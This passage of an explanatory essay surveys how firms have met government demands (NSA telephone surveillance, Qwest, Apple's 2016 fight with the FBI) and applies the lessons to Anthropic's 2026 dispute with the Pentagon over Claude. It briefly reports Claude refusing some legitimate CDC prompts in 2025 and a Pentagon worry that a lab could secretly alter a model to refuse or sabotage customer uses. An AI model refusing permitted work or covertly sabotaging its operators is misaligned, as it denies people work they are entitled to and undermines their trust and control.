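# When technology firms refuse or quietly cooperate with government demands, and what it means for AI labs

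## What can a government ask of a technology firm, and how can the firm answer?

Governments depend on private companies for much of what they want to know and do. Telephone carriers keep call records, Apple makes phones that suspects carry, and a handful of AI labs (the companies that train the most capable AI models) own systems that soldiers and intelligence officers now want to use. Officials ask these companies for help, buy from them, serve orders on them and occasionally threaten them. Most of these dealings are routine. In the first half of 2017, US law enforcement sent Facebook 32,716 requests covering 52,280 accounts, according to *Cooperation or Resistance?*, a 2018 *Harvard Law Review* chapter. Google received 16,823 requests in the same period, and both companies handed over at least some data more than 80% of the time.

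Disputes arise when a firm thinks a demand goes too far, or when the public later learns that a firm helped too readily. Most of the precedents for AI come from four American episodes. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, telephone carriers, AT&T above all, helped the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for US intelligence, to collect traffic without warrants. In 2016 Apple fought a court order to help the FBI unlock an iPhone used by one of the San Bernardino terrorists. In 2018 Google employees protested against the company's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that applied AI to drone footage. In early 2026 Anthropic, the lab that makes the Claude models, refused to let the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, called the Department of War since September 2025) use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or for mass surveillance of Americans.

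### What officials can demand

The mildest demand is an informal request, which no law obliges the firm to grant. A firm that agrees is cooperating voluntarily, even if it does so in secret. During the Second World War, the telegraph company Western Union informally agreed to give US intelligence agencies copies of all international cables. The arrangement, Operation Shamrock, continued for thirty years after the war with no legal basis, and a Senate committee exposed it in 1976. *Cooperation or Resistance?* suggests that firms agree to such requests out of patriotism and a wish to stay on good terms with their regulators. The second reason makes it harder to call the cooperation voluntary. Global Voices, a publication that covers online rights, reported complaints about police requests that "look and sound more like threats". The law also limits what a firm can volunteer. Under the Stored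 Communications Act of 1986, a US provider generally may not disclose the contents of customers' messages without valid legal process.

When the government is a customer, it can make its demand through a contract term. *Governance of Data Purchases by European Intelligence Agencies*, from the think tank interface, describes security agencies spending millions on data and services from private firms, much of it through voluntary deals. AI labs limit what customers may do with their models through a usage policy, which is part of the contract. The Pentagon instead wants an "all lawful uses" clause, which would let it use a model for anything the law allows, whatever the lab's policy says. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered such language into the department's AI contracts on 9 January 2026, arguing that no vendor should hold a veto over military operations. Anthropic argued that Claude could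 not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that lawmakers had not written surveillance law with AI in mind. The dispute was over contract terms. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its policy on the Pentagon's systems and could not see how the department used the model, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

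A compulsory order is a demand backed by a statute or a court, with penalties for disobeying. Of the 32,716 requests Facebook received, 19,393 were search warrants and 7,632 were subpoenas, which are legal demands for documents or data. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) set up a secret court to approve intelligence surveillance inside the United States. Under Section 702, which Congress added in 2008, the government can direct communications firms to help target foreigners abroad without individual warrants.

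Nearly all such orders concern data the firm already holds. Ordering a firm to make or supply something is a bigger step. When the FBI wanted Apple to write new software, it relied on the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets federal courts issue orders needed to carry out their other lawful orders. The Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president require firms to fill government orders first and direct industry for national defence, might apply to an AI lab in a similar way.

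Officials can also threaten the firm with a penalty outside the deal under negotiation. Losing the deal itself is ordinary commerce. Judge Rita Lin, who heard Anthropic's suit in California, gave two examples unrelated to weapons or surveillance in her *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling* of March 2026. The president's ban on Anthropic meant that the National Endowment for the Arts could not use Claude to design its website. Hegseth's ban meant that a company running its customer-service chatbot on Claude could not be a defence contractor.

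One conversation can contain several of these. At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he said, he would cut it off from other agencies and from anyone affiliated with the department, and declare it a supply chain risk, a formal finding that lets the US military exclude a supplier as a security danger. He said he might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. AP's *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon's Anthropic ultimatum* (2026) reported that the existing contract was also at stake. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since one implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the other that it is essential to it.

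### What a firm can do about it

A firm can answer in roughly six ways, including open and secret compliance. Facebook, Google and Twitter comply openly and publish counts of the requests they receive, so outsiders can see the scale even if they never see an individual case. Western Union complied secretly.

A firm can challenge a demand in court. In January 2006 Google refused a Justice Department subpoena for the search queries of millions of users, which the government wanted as evidence to defend a child-protection law. Microsoft, Yahoo and AOL had complied with similar subpoenas without objecting. Google called the demand overbroad and eventually turned over only some of the records. A legislature can undo such a victory by changing the law. Microsoft persuaded a federal appeals court in 2016 that a US warrant did not reach emails on its server in Ireland, but Congress rewrote the statute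 in 2018, before the Supreme Court ruled.

A firm can also redesign its product so that it cannot comply. The standard example is strong encryption. If Apple cannot read a locked iPhone, it cannot hand over the phone's contents, even under a warrant. This protects a firm only against future demands, and only while it controls the product, so an AI lab is in a weaker position than a phone maker. The closest a lab can come is to train its model to refuse. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. But the Pentagon runs its own copy, and once Anthropic has delivered a model for those systems, it cannot access, alter or shut it down. It could build refusals only into the next model. A buyer may also see hidden refusals as sabotage. The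 Pentagon argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a model in advance to suit its own moral and policy views.

The remaining answers are to give up the deal or shut down the product. Anthropic offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another vendor. The encrypted email provider Lavabit shut itself down. Closing is the most expensive of the six answers, and it does not cancel an order the firm has already received.

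### Declining a sale and disobeying an order

In ordinary commerce, a firm can refuse to sell. If a firm and an agency cannot agree on terms, the firm loses the revenue and the agency buys elsewhere. Both sides in Anthropic's suit accepted this much, and the court described the department as "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice". Judge Lin wrote in her March ruling that a department worried about its chain of command "could just stop using Claude", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*.

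A firm cannot simply decline an order. If it thinks the order is unlawful, it can ask a judge to cancel it, but ignoring it risks fines, contempt of court or, under the Defense Production Act, criminal prosecution. Alan Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, thought a lab facing such an order would most likely comply under protest and immediately ask a court to suspend it, which can happen within days.

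US courts give an agency more latitude as a buyer than as a sovereign. An agency that ends a contract, or declines to award one, uses contractual power, and if the contractor complains that the agency was punishing its speech, judges weigh that speech against the agency's interest in getting its work done. An agency that forbids other companies to deal with the firm is using a power no ordinary customer has. The California court put the measures against Anthropic in the second category. The government argued that Anthropic's refusal had revealed a security risk, and that it would have reached the same assessment if the company had said nothing in public. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, which tracks a parallel case in Washington under a different statute, shows an appeals court taking a wider view of the Secretary's powers, and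 listed that case as ongoing in November 2026.

The government can also at least argue that it may compel a sale a firm has declined, because the Defense Production Act lets the president "require acceptance and performance" of contracts. How far that power extends to AI models is unsettled, and the uncertainty is useful to officials. Rozenshtein argues that Hegseth needed only a threat credible enough to change what the company did, not a win in court.

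### What secrecy takes away

A gag order is a legal ban on telling anyone that a demand was received. It prevents a firm from complying openly or campaigning publicly against the demand, and a firm that closes its service under one may be unable to tell customers why. The firm can still go to court, but customers cannot easily do so, because they do not know anything has happened to them and so struggle to show that they have a right to sue.

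Microsoft sued the US government in 2016, alleging that it routinely attached secrecy orders to its demands for customer data, often with no end date and no facts in the case to justify them. In October 2017 the Justice Department issued tighter guidelines to its prosecutors, and Microsoft dropped the suit. Hardly anyone outside the government except a company receiving the orders could have brought that complaint, because nobody else could count them.

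Voluntary cooperation rarely needs a gag order, because both sides prefer to keep it quiet. Secrecy makes it easier for a firm to please the government, because customers who don't know about the help won't object to it. If the cooperation becomes public, the firm can lose business. After Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked documents on the agency's surveillance in 2013, forecasts of the losses to American technology companies ranged from $35 billion to $180 billion.

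### Firms as "surveillance intermediaries"

The best-known account of why firms resist is Rozenshtein's *Surveillance Intermediaries* (2018). He was working at the Justice Department when he posted the draft in 2017, so he knew the government's side of these arguments (Anderson, *Alan Z. Rozenshtein on Digital Communications and Data Storage Companies*, 2017). The title refers to companies such as Apple, Google and Facebook, which dominate digital communications and data storage and whose cooperation government surveillance relies on. These companies must obey the law but have considerable discretion in how they do so, and Rozenshtein argued that they have financial and ideological reasons to use that discretion against the government.

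Rozenshtein described three techniques. In "proceduralism and litigiousness", the firm stops cooperating voluntarily, does the legal minimum and sues often. "Technological unilateralism" means redesigning products to make surveillance harder. "Policy mobilization" means rallying legislators and the public against surveillance. He thought the effects of these techniques were mixed. Lawsuits and publicity let judges, Congress and voters supervise surveillance, but redesign can undermine democratic control by stopping the government from using powers that a legislature has lawfully given it. He also warned that these firms often have idiosyncratic views on surveillance and may not deserve the trust they earn by resisting.

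*Cooperation or Resistance?*, published the same year, accepts much of this but doubts that resistance is the general rule. AT&T cooperated eagerly with the NSA. Decades after Shamrock, Western Union returned to informal cooperation following the 2001 attacks. The chapter attributes the variation to bad publicity, how a company stores its data, how it earns its money, and whether its important customers are businesses or individuals. Google resisted the 2006 subpoena days before it launched a censored search engine in China, and many commentators suspected that it wanted to repair its reputation. Apple sells phones, so strong encryption helps its business, while companies that make their money from users' data need to keep access to it. On this evidence, a firm's past resistance is a poor guide to what it will do next time unless its incentives are the same.

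Rozenshtein's theory needs adjusting for AI labs because the government can often get what they sell from another firm. A phone company or email provider may be the only one holding a given suspect's messages, so the government has a strong reason to compel it. A lab that sells a general-purpose model usually has rivals, and any of them may be able and willing to do what it refused. Hegseth told Anthropic in February 2026 that the department had many other vendors who had never raised the same concerns. A lab can therefore decline more easily without being compelled, but its refusal may change little about what the government ends up doing.

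### The company and the people inside it

Asking whether an AI lab could refuse a government demand raises two questions. The first is whether the company, through its executives, could turn down a contract term, resist an order or survive a punishment, which depends on statutes, courts, revenue and rivals. The second is whether the engineers and researchers who do the work could refuse. They do not sign the contracts and may not know their terms, particularly if the work is classified. They can object, organise, decline an assignment or resign, and whether any of that stops a project depends on how many of them act and how easily the company can replace them.

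A company might refuse work that some of its staff would gladly have done, or agree to work over the objections of employees it needs. By late February 2026, leading labs other than Anthropic had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms, at least for unclassified work. Two weeks later, employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the Washington appeals court.

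## Why did telephone companies help the NSA without warrants?

The carriers that helped the NSA after 2001 were repeating what telegraph companies had done half a century earlier under Operation SHAMROCK. *Recollections of the Church Committee's Investigation of NSA*, by Snider, the lawyer who investigated the operation for the Senate committee in 1975, is the fullest account. In August 1945 Army officers visited RCA Global, ITT World Communications and Western Union and asked to keep receiving the foreign telegrams they had been getting under wartime censorship. ITT refused at first, but gave way when it learned that the other two would cooperate if the Attorney General said the operation was "not illegal". The copying began soon afterwards, without any opinion from the Attorney General.

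The Communications Act of 1934 barred the companies' employees from divulging the contents of foreign messages, and the companies' own lawyers had advised that peacetime interception would be illegal. Each company let only two or three people know about the arrangement. In 1947 the companies asked the government to promise not to prosecute them. James Forrestal, the Secretary of Defense, gave that promise in President Truman's name but warned that he could not bind his successors. He then quietly asked Congress to change the 1934 Act, but the amendment never reached the floor. In 1949 the companies asked Forrestal's successor for a second promise. Snider reports no later request, though the copying continued for another 26 years.

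According to the Church Committee (1975), RCA and ITT handed over most of their international traffic, while Western Union International sorted its own and supplied only the messages of certain foreign targets and everything sent to one country. Executives told Snider they had assumed the NSA wanted only foreign intelligence, but none knew of their company ever asking for an assurance of this. The NSA also searched the telegrams for Americans on a "watch list", which held 600 citizens' names in 1973 and by then included antiwar and civil rights activists.

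Snider recommended leaving the companies' names out of the committee's report, arguing that they had acted out of patriotism and that publicity would lead to lawsuits. The committee's chief counsel replied that the companies owed their customers privacy and deserved to be exposed. The committee published the names, and the companies were sued.

FISA, passed in 1978 partly in response to these revelations, restricted the government but also gave carriers legal protection they had lacked since 1945. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 Amendments Act of 2007* (2007) explains that a carrier could not be sued for obeying a FISA court order. The same protection applied if the carrier had a written certification, from the Attorney General or certain other officers, that the law required no warrant and that all statutory requirements had been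 met. By 2001, telephone companies therefore had two recognised ways to help the NSA without being sued.

### The programme of October 2001

Days after the attacks of 11 September, Vice President Dick Cheney asked whether the NSA could do more. General Michael Hayden, its director, said it could not within its existing powers, and described the powers that would help. Cheney's counsel, David Addington, drafted an order, and President Bush signed it on 4 October 2001. It ran for thirty days, and Bush kept renewing it until January 2007. Most of what the public knows about the companies' part comes from the NSA Office of the Inspector General's *NSA IG Report* (2009), a classified working draft that Snowden leaked.

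The NSA argued that going through the FISA court was too slow. An ordinary application took four to six weeks to produce data and even an emergency one took a day or more, while terrorist suspects could change phone numbers and email accounts faster than that. The 1978 law also suited the internet poorly, because the NSA needed a court order to collect a foreigner's messages from an American webmail company's servers, even if the foreigner was abroad. The House intelligence committee began work on an amendment that September, but the effort died. The inspector general could not establish why, but heard that officials feared a public debate would expose their methods.

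Bush's order covered the content and metadata of telephone calls and internet communications. Metadata means who contacted whom, when and for how long, but not what they said. To collect content, the NSA needed probable cause to believe that one party was in Afghanistan or involved in international terrorism. Over the life of the programme, it targeted about 37,664 telephone numbers and email addresses for content collection, 8% of them American. The metadata collection was far broader because analysts wanted to trace everyone a suspect's number had contacted, and then those people's contacts. This works only if the database already holds the records of people nobody suspects.

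The companies did much of the work themselves. NSA managers sent them target telephone numbers, and the companies programmed their own equipment to collect the content of the calls. To collect internet content, the NSA sent instructions directly to devices installed on company premises. Two carriers also supplied call detail records, the logs they kept for billing and engineering, covering every call on their long-distance and international networks. Employees with security clearances bundled the logs into large files and sent them to the NSA hourly or daily over classified lines. According to an NSA presentation cited in The Intercept's *History of US Surveillance Shows Need for New Limits* (2015), AT&T filtered out domestic communications before delivering anything.

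### Whom the agency asked, and who said no

The inspector general's draft identifies the companies only by letter. Company A, the largest, is generally believed to be AT&T. Three carriers gave the NSA access to about 81% of international calls into and out of the United States, so the agency didn't need to recruit the whole industry. It didn't seek help from local telephone companies because they would have provided mainly domestic calls.

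| Company | What the NSA wanted | Answer | Reason in the draft |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Access to 39% of international calls, plus internet data | Agreed, October 2001 | Had already offered to help |
| B | Access to 28% of international calls, plus internet data | Agreed, October 2001 | Had already offered to help |
| C | Access to 14% of international calls, plus internet data | Agreed, October 2001 | None given |
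| D (internet provider) | Support for the programme | Minimal: some email content, April to November 2003 | None given |
| E | Call records for the 2002 Winter Olympics in Salt Lake City | Chief executive agreed; general counsel eventually declined | None given |
| F (internet provider) | Email content | Chief executive agreed; company never took part | Fear of liability |
| G | Support for the programme | NSA dropped the request in 2003 | General counsel wanted outside legal advice |

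Companies A and B had asked the NSA "what can we do to help?" before Bush signed any authorization. Company B had noticed odd patterns in domestic calling around 11 September and offered its records, but the NSA had no authority to accept them and suggested the company go to the FBI.

Once it had the president's order, the NSA sent staff to see officials with security clearances at A, B and C, and all three companies agreed within days. NSA staff told them that taking part was voluntary and, according to the draft, understood if a firm thought the liability was too great. None of the three officially knew that the others had joined. They started collecting after being promised letters, the first of which are dated 16 October. The draft's chronology is slightly inconsistent, because the NSA's liaison staff learn of the programme on 8 October but the first telephone content is dated 6 and 7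 October. Perhaps the carriers, which already supplied calls to the agency under older authorities, widened an existing feed.

Lawyers were the main obstacle at the companies that refused or nearly refused, and the secrecy rules made it hard for them to do their work. The chief executives of companies E and F agreed to help, but both companies later stayed out, E because its general counsel decided so and F because of liability. Company G's general counsel only asked to consult an outside lawyer, and the NSA judged that telling one more person was riskier than losing the company. Hayden needed White House approval before he could clear a provider's outside counsel to hear about the programme. Lawyers for an AI lab with classified contracts could also need the government's permission to learn what they are advising on.

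### What the letters told the companies

The NSA sent 147 letters requesting assistance between October 2001 and December 2006. Companies A and B received 44 each and C received 46, roughly one every six weeks, matching the president's renewals of the programme. In the first letter, the agency asked for help "to collect intelligence vital to the national security" and said that the president had authorised the work under Article II of the Constitution, which sets out his powers, and that the Attorney General had agreed. Later letters repeated this and warned of another attack. Alberto Gonzales, then White House counsel, later said it was important for the cooperating companies to know that the Attorney General had approved.

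The letters did not include the legal reasoning, and the NSA did not have it either. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), whose opinions bind the executive branch, had written an opinion supporting the programme, but Addington refused to show it to the NSA. He read a few paragraphs of it to the agency's general counsel over a secure telephone. Hayden never asked for the opinion or read it, so the carriers were relying on a second-hand summary. The NSA's inspector general called it "strange" to have to run a secret programme that everyone knew raised legal questions without being told the theory behind it.

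In March 2004 the Justice Department withdrew part of its support. Jack Goldsmith, the new head of the OLC, had reviewed the programme and found three of the four kinds of collection legally supportable, but concluded that FISA and the criminal wiretap law prohibited the bulk collection of internet metadata as the NSA was doing it. James Comey, the deputy attorney general, was standing in for John Ashcroft, who was in hospital, and refused to certify the renewal. Gonzales and the White House chief of staff went to Ashcroft's bedside on 10 March, but he also refused to sign. The next day Gonzales certified the order himself. emptywheel's *The 2009 Draft NSA IG Report Makes No Mention of One Illegal Practice* (2013), a post by a blogger who followed the programme closely, argues that the data-mining of Americans was part of what Goldsmith and Comey had found illegal.

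Hayden had to decide whether to go ahead without the Attorney General's approval. Addington asked him, "Will you do it?" Hayden went ahead, reasoning that the members of Congress he had briefed the day before supported the programme, that it was valuable, and that NSA lawyers thought it lawful.

The companies could see from the letters of 12 March 2004 that the Counsel to the President had approved the programme's legality, whereas every earlier letter had named the Attorney General. The Senate committee, which read the whole correspondence, found one such letter, covering less than sixty days. The draft mentions no company that stopped or asked why. Only the internet metadata collection stopped, because Bush rescinded the authority for it on 19 March, after senior Justice Department officials prepared to resign. The FISA court approved essentially the same collection in July, with limits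 on which links the NSA could tap and how many people could see the data.

Only Company C had already sought legal assurance. In June 2003, twenty months into the program, its general counsel and chief of staff cited liability and asked for a written opinion from the Attorney General and a directive to comply. In August, Ashcroft sent a letter that called the government's request lawful and directed the company to obey. On paper, the company's voluntary cooperation now looked more like an order, though no court or statute backed it.

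In January 2006, after the programme had become front-page news, the Attorney General finally sent companies A, B and C the certification that federal law had provided for all along. His letters stated, in the words of the statute, that the law required no warrant and that all statutory requirements had been met. For more than four years before that, the carriers had mostly accepted weaker assurances.

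### Qwest and Joseph Nacchio

The best-known refusal came from Qwest, a Denver company that ran local telephone service across much of the American West. In May 2006 USA Today reported that the NSA had been collecting the call records of tens of millions of Americans and that Qwest had declined to supply them. A lawyer for Joseph Nacchio, Qwest's chief executive until June 2002, confirmed that Nacchio had refused because the government had produced no warrant or other legal process.

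Nacchio was then facing trial for insider trading. In April 2007 a jury convicted him on 19 of 42 counts for selling about $52 million of Qwest shares while knowing that the company was unlikely to meet its public revenue targets. The judge sentenced him to six years. In court papers unsealed that October, Nacchio's lawyers wrote that at a meeting at NSA headquarters on 27 February 2001, the agency had asked Qwest for something he considered illegal. They said that he refused, and that the NSA then shut Qwest out of Groundbreaker, a large contract to run the agency's computer and telephone systems. The defence wanted to explain the share sales by arguing that an executive who expects lucrative secret contracts has reason to think his company's prospects are better than they look from outside, but the jury never heard this argument.

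The NSA may have withheld a contract from Qwest, as Nacchio claimed. Agencies do favour cooperative suppliers, but the relevant papers were so heavily censored that outsiders can neither confirm nor reject this. His claim that the prosecution was itself a punishment is much harder to believe. The case rested on warnings his own staff had given him about revenue, and regulators were separately pursuing Qwest over its accounts. Qwest paid $250 million in 2004 to settle federal charges of accounting fraud. An appeals panel overturned Nacchio's conviction in 2008 because the trial judge had excluded an expert witness, but the full court reinstated it in 2009. Nacchio also had an obvious motive to present himself as punished for his principles. Still, his conviction over share sales is not evidence about what happened at Fort Meade, even though people sometimes cite it that way.

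If Nacchio was right, the NSA was already seeking carriers' help in February 2001, seven months before the September 11 attacks. That request would not have been for the programme Bush authorised in October.

The inspector general's draft further complicates the heroic account of Qwest's refusal. It does not name Company E, but E may well be Qwest, because the NSA asked E for call records to protect the Salt Lake City Olympics and Utah was Qwest territory. If so, Nacchio was the chief executive who agreed to cooperate on 11 February 2002, eight days before the company sent the NSA a written plan for copying its call records, and he had left by the time the general counsel gave the final refusal. The draft mentions no penalty for E, F or G, but it is the NSA's own account, and contract awards were outside its scope.

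### Exposure, lawsuits and immunity

The New York Times revealed the programme on 16 December 2005, after holding the story for about a year at the government's request. Bush confirmed part of it the next day. A month later Mark Klein, a retired AT&T technician, took company documents to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group. Klein had worked in an AT&T building in San Francisco where engineers had fitted splitters to fibre-optic cables carrying internet traffic. The splitters divided the light, sending one copy of the signal on as normal and the other to Room 641A, which only a technician cleared by the NSA could enter.

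Klein's evidence suggested that AT&T was copying everything on those cables, including domestic messages. The inspector general's draft describes a narrower program, in which the NSA chose links that carried mostly foreign traffic and then searched for particular targets. Both accounts can be true, because Klein knew what went into the room but could not see what the machines inside kept.

The foundation sued AT&T on behalf of its customers in January 2006, in Hepting v. AT&T. The government intervened and asked the judge, Vaughn Walker, to dismiss the case under the state secrets privilege, which lets the executive keep evidence out of court when disclosure would harm national security. Walker refused in July 2006. He found that officials had already admitted too much for the programme's existence to count as a secret, and wrote that no reasonable company could have thought the dragnet the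 customers alleged was legal. By October 2007, judges had gathered more than forty suits over the programme in the same court, with plaintiffs claiming hundreds of billions of dollars in damages. Several state utility commissions had also opened investigations.

The secrecy that had protected the carriers now kept them from defending themselves in court. The government claimed privilege over whether any given company had helped, so a company with a valid certification could not show it to the judge, and a company that had never taken part could not prove it. The Senate committee cited this in arguing for immunity. It also found that the carriers had acted in good faith, given the letters they received and when they received them, but it declined to say whether the programme was legal. Carriers are well placed to insist on proper papers before they help, and the committee worried that granting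 immunity too freely would remove their reason to do so. It therefore proposed a single grant of immunity, limited to assistance between September 2001 and January 2007.

The House wanted the lawsuits to continue. According to the Congressional Research Service, its version of the bill would have had a court hear the secret evidence under safeguards and ordered an audit of the programme. The dispute held up the whole surveillance bill, and an interim law expired in early 2008 while Congress argued. Yahoo was fighting the government in secret under that law at the time. Lederman (2008) pointed out in *Debunking the FISA/PAA Myths* that Bush had blocked an extension by threatening a veto. Lederman wrote that if the country was in as much danger without the law as its defenders claimed, letting it lapse over the carriers' immunity was unconscionable.

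Congress gave the companies the immunity Bush wanted in the FISA Amendments Act, which he signed on 10 July 2008. The act required judges to dismiss a suit once the Attorney General certified that the company had either received written assurance that the programme was legal or not helped at all. It also created Section 702 and ordered the inspectors general of the participating agencies to review the programme, which led to the draft. Walker dismissed the carrier cases in June 2009. An appeals court upheld the immunity in December 2011, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the customers' appeal in October 2012. No court ever decided whether the companies had broken the law. Whether Congress was right to excuse them is covered in the later discussion of refusing an elected government.

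### Testing the explanations

The companies and their defenders have always cited patriotism, which is a persuasive explanation for the first weeks after the September 11 attacks. Two carriers volunteered before anyone had asked them or promised them anything, at a time when intelligence agencies expected more attacks. Decades earlier, the RCA executive who set up the company's part in SHAMROCK told Snider that the Army had asked and that was enough for him. Patriotism does not explain as well why the help continued for more than five years, after the sense of emergency had faded, or why other companies that had lived through the same attacks stayed out.

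Legal reassurance explains some of the cooperation that patriotism does not. Carriers wanted a letter for every renewal, and Company C wanted more than that. Yet Companies E and F had their chief executives' consent and heard the same claims of presidential authority, and their doubts still prevailed. The carriers also did not act as if their cooperation depended on the quality of the legal advice, since it seems to have caused no trouble when the White House counsel replaced the Attorney General as signer of the letters in March 2004. The letters look more like insurance, because they gave a company something to show if the arrangement became public. In 2008 Congress accepted them as roughly that kind of protection.

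The clearest difference between the firms that agreed and those that refused is that Companies A, B and C were already NSA partners. They had supplied calls to the agency before 2001 under lawful authorities and employed people with top-secret clearances, and some had equipment and staff in place. Nobody at Company D held the clearance needed to store the letters, so the NSA kept them. For the three partners, the October 2001 request extended work they were already doing, and refusing would have meant a dispute with a long-standing customer.

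Government business is therefore a plausible motive, but hard to prove. In *All the President's Spies*, a 2008 article in the California Law Review, the law professor Jon Michaels argued that intelligence agencies favour informal deals with companies because these avoid the warrants and oversight that a formal demand would bring. His example of what a firm can gain is the delivery company FedEx, in an account quoted by Balkinization's *Many Deaths of Privacy* (2009). After its chief executive announced that he would cooperate up to the point of harming shareholders, FedEx received special access to government security databases, the only seat held by a private company on an FBI regional terrorism task force, and a licence from Tennessee to run its own police force. Such favours can encourage other companies to cooperate even if there was no explicit exchange.

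There is less evidence about the telephone carriers. The NSA spent about $146 million on the programme from 2002 to 2006, part of it on "collaborative partnerships" with companies, but the draft does not break the sum down by firm. That is very little money for businesses of their size, so any commercial motive would have to lie in their other federal contracts. Payment was not necessary in the earlier case of the telegraph companies. The NSA's former deputy director told Snider that none of them "ever got a nickel", and their witnesses swore they had received no favours.

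Dependence on regulators also poorly explains why telephone companies responded differently from one another. Carriers need federal approval for mergers, licences and new services. Breslow, writing for the PBS programme Frontline about another kind of secret demand, quotes a view that many observers share: big companies with regulatory business "don't want to annoy the authorities." This reasonably explains why telephone companies are generally more obliging than, say, search engines. But Qwest was as heavily regulated as AT&T, and in 2002 it was asking federal regulators for permission to sell long-distance service in its home states. If fear of regulators had decided the matter, Qwest should have been among the first to agree.

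Customers' expectations may matter more. In 2013, after the Snowden leaks, Verizon executive John Stratton said that "consumer-centric" internet firms had to "grandstand a bit" for their users, while his own company treated surveillance as a matter of national security. emptywheel took the remark as another sign that telephone companies had long cooperated willingly. The best evidence, though, is what changed when the carriers' customers found out.

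After the Times story, one carrier told the NSA that it no longer wanted to hand over call records on the president's authority alone and asked for a court order compelling it to do so. The law had not changed that winter, and the Justice Department's 2004 opinion still supported the collection. As emptywheel noticed, the inspector general never explains why the company changed its position just then. The simplest reading is that secrecy was a large part of why the carriers had cooperated, and that the legal risk they had accepted since 2001 became unacceptable once outsiders could see it. Government lawyers drafted an application, the FISA court signed the order on 24 May 2006, and the NSA went on receiving the call records without a day's interruption.

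## How did Apple refuse the FBI in 2016, and did it win?

For years Apple had helped investigators on roughly the terms that the nervous carrier asked for in 2006. If agents had a warrant and a locked iPhone, Apple would extract the data once a court ordered it to, and it supplied the technical wording for the order. *Memorandum and Order*, a ruling by James Orenstein (2016), a federal magistrate judge in Brooklyn, put the number of such cases at 70 or more. By February 2016 a Homeland Security agent had told a court that Apple had a backlog of nine to twelve months, according to the news report *Apple spells out what it would take to comply*.

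Apple began contesting these orders in October 2015. The most famous one came in February 2016 and concerned a phone that a terrorist had used. Apple never had to write any of the software the FBI wanted, but no court in that case ruled that the order was unlawful, and the FBI got into the phone anyway.

### The phone and its passcode

On 2 December 2015 Syed Rizwan Farook and his wife, Tashfeen Malik, killed 14 people and injured 22 at a gathering of Farook's colleagues in San Bernardino, California. Both died in a shoot-out with police that day. On 3 December the FBI seized Farook's work phone, an iPhone 5c that belonged to the county health department. The FBI had a warrant, the county consented to the search, and Farook had signed a policy allowing the county to search its devices. Because nobody with a claim to the phone objected, it was an unusually good test case for the government.

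The phone ran Apple's iOS 9 operating system, which encrypts files using the user's passcode and a 256-bit number that the manufacturer fuses into the phone. Because that number stays in the hardware, passcode guesses have to run on the phone itself, and copying the encrypted files to a faster computer doesn't help.

A short numeric passcode is easy to guess by brute force, so Apple limits guessing. A person has to type each code by hand. The first four wrong codes cause no delay, but the fifth causes a wait of one minute, the sixth five minutes, the seventh and eighth fifteen minutes each, and the ninth an hour. If the owner has switched on auto-erase, the tenth wrong code destroys the key material, which makes the files permanently unreadable. The county told the FBI that it had given Farook the phone with auto-erase on.

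The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Order Compelling Apple, Inc. to Assist Agents in Search* (2016), which Magistrate Judge Sheri Pym signed on 16 February, required Apple to remove all three limits. Apple had to:

1. bypass or disable auto-erase, whether or not it was on;
2. let the FBI submit passcodes electronically, through the phone's port or a wireless connection;
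3. ensure that the software added no delay between guesses beyond what the hardware itself needed.

The hardware needs about 80 milliseconds to test a code. Trying all 10,000 four-digit codes would take about 13 minutes, and trying all million six-digit codes would take about 22 hours. On average, finding the right code would take half as long. Trying every six-character code that mixes lower-case letters and digits would take about five and a half years, so the order would have been little use if the owner had chosen such a passcode.

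The FBI could not write this software itself because iPhones run only software that Apple has cryptographically signed. Judge Pym tried to contain the risk in her order. The software would run in the phone's temporary memory, and Apple would code it to work only on that phone. Apple could keep the phone on its premises while the FBI sent in guesses remotely. It could also propose another method, name its cost, and ask the court for relief within five business days.

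### What Apple had already given the FBI

Apple had cooperated up to this point. It had handed over Farook's online backups and other customer information in response to four court orders, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Apple*, and its engineers had advised the FBI on other ways to get the rest of the data. Apple encrypts backups in iCloud, its online storage service, but it held a key to them, so it could read backed-up data that was locked on the phone.

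The phone had backed itself up almost weekly until the last backup on 19 October 2015, about six weeks before the attack. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Government's Ex Parte Application for Order Compelling Apple Inc. to Assist Agents* (2016) suggested that Farook might have turned the backups off to hide evidence. Phone company records showed that he and Malik had communicated on this phone between July and November, but the backups contained no record of it.

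Apple had suggested connecting the phone to a Wi-Fi network it already knew, which might have prompted a new backup. This could not work because the county had reset the account's password at the FBI's request while the FBI held the phone. James Comey, the FBI director, told Congress that the reset was a mistake, but the Justice Department defended it in court as a reasoned decision by experienced agents.

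Apple's public account of its past help to law enforcement was a little misleading, because it distinguished between unlocking a phone and extracting its data, a difference that would hardly matter to an investigator. *Thank you for your support*, a set of answers that Apple's chief executive Tim Cook (2016) sent to staff, says "No" to the question of whether Apple had ever unlocked iPhones for law enforcement. A few lines later, it explains that Apple had extracted data from phones running versions older than iOS 8, under court orders.

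### Did the All Writs Act reach this far?

Both sides argued from *United States v. New York Telephone* (1977). In that case, FBI agents investigating a gambling operation wanted to use a pen register, a device that records the numbers a telephone dials, and needed the phone company's help to install it. The Supreme Court held that a judge could compel that help under the All Writs Act because the company was not too far removed from the matter, the order did not burden it unreasonably, and the agents could not do the job without its help. Courts have treated these reasons as a three-part test.

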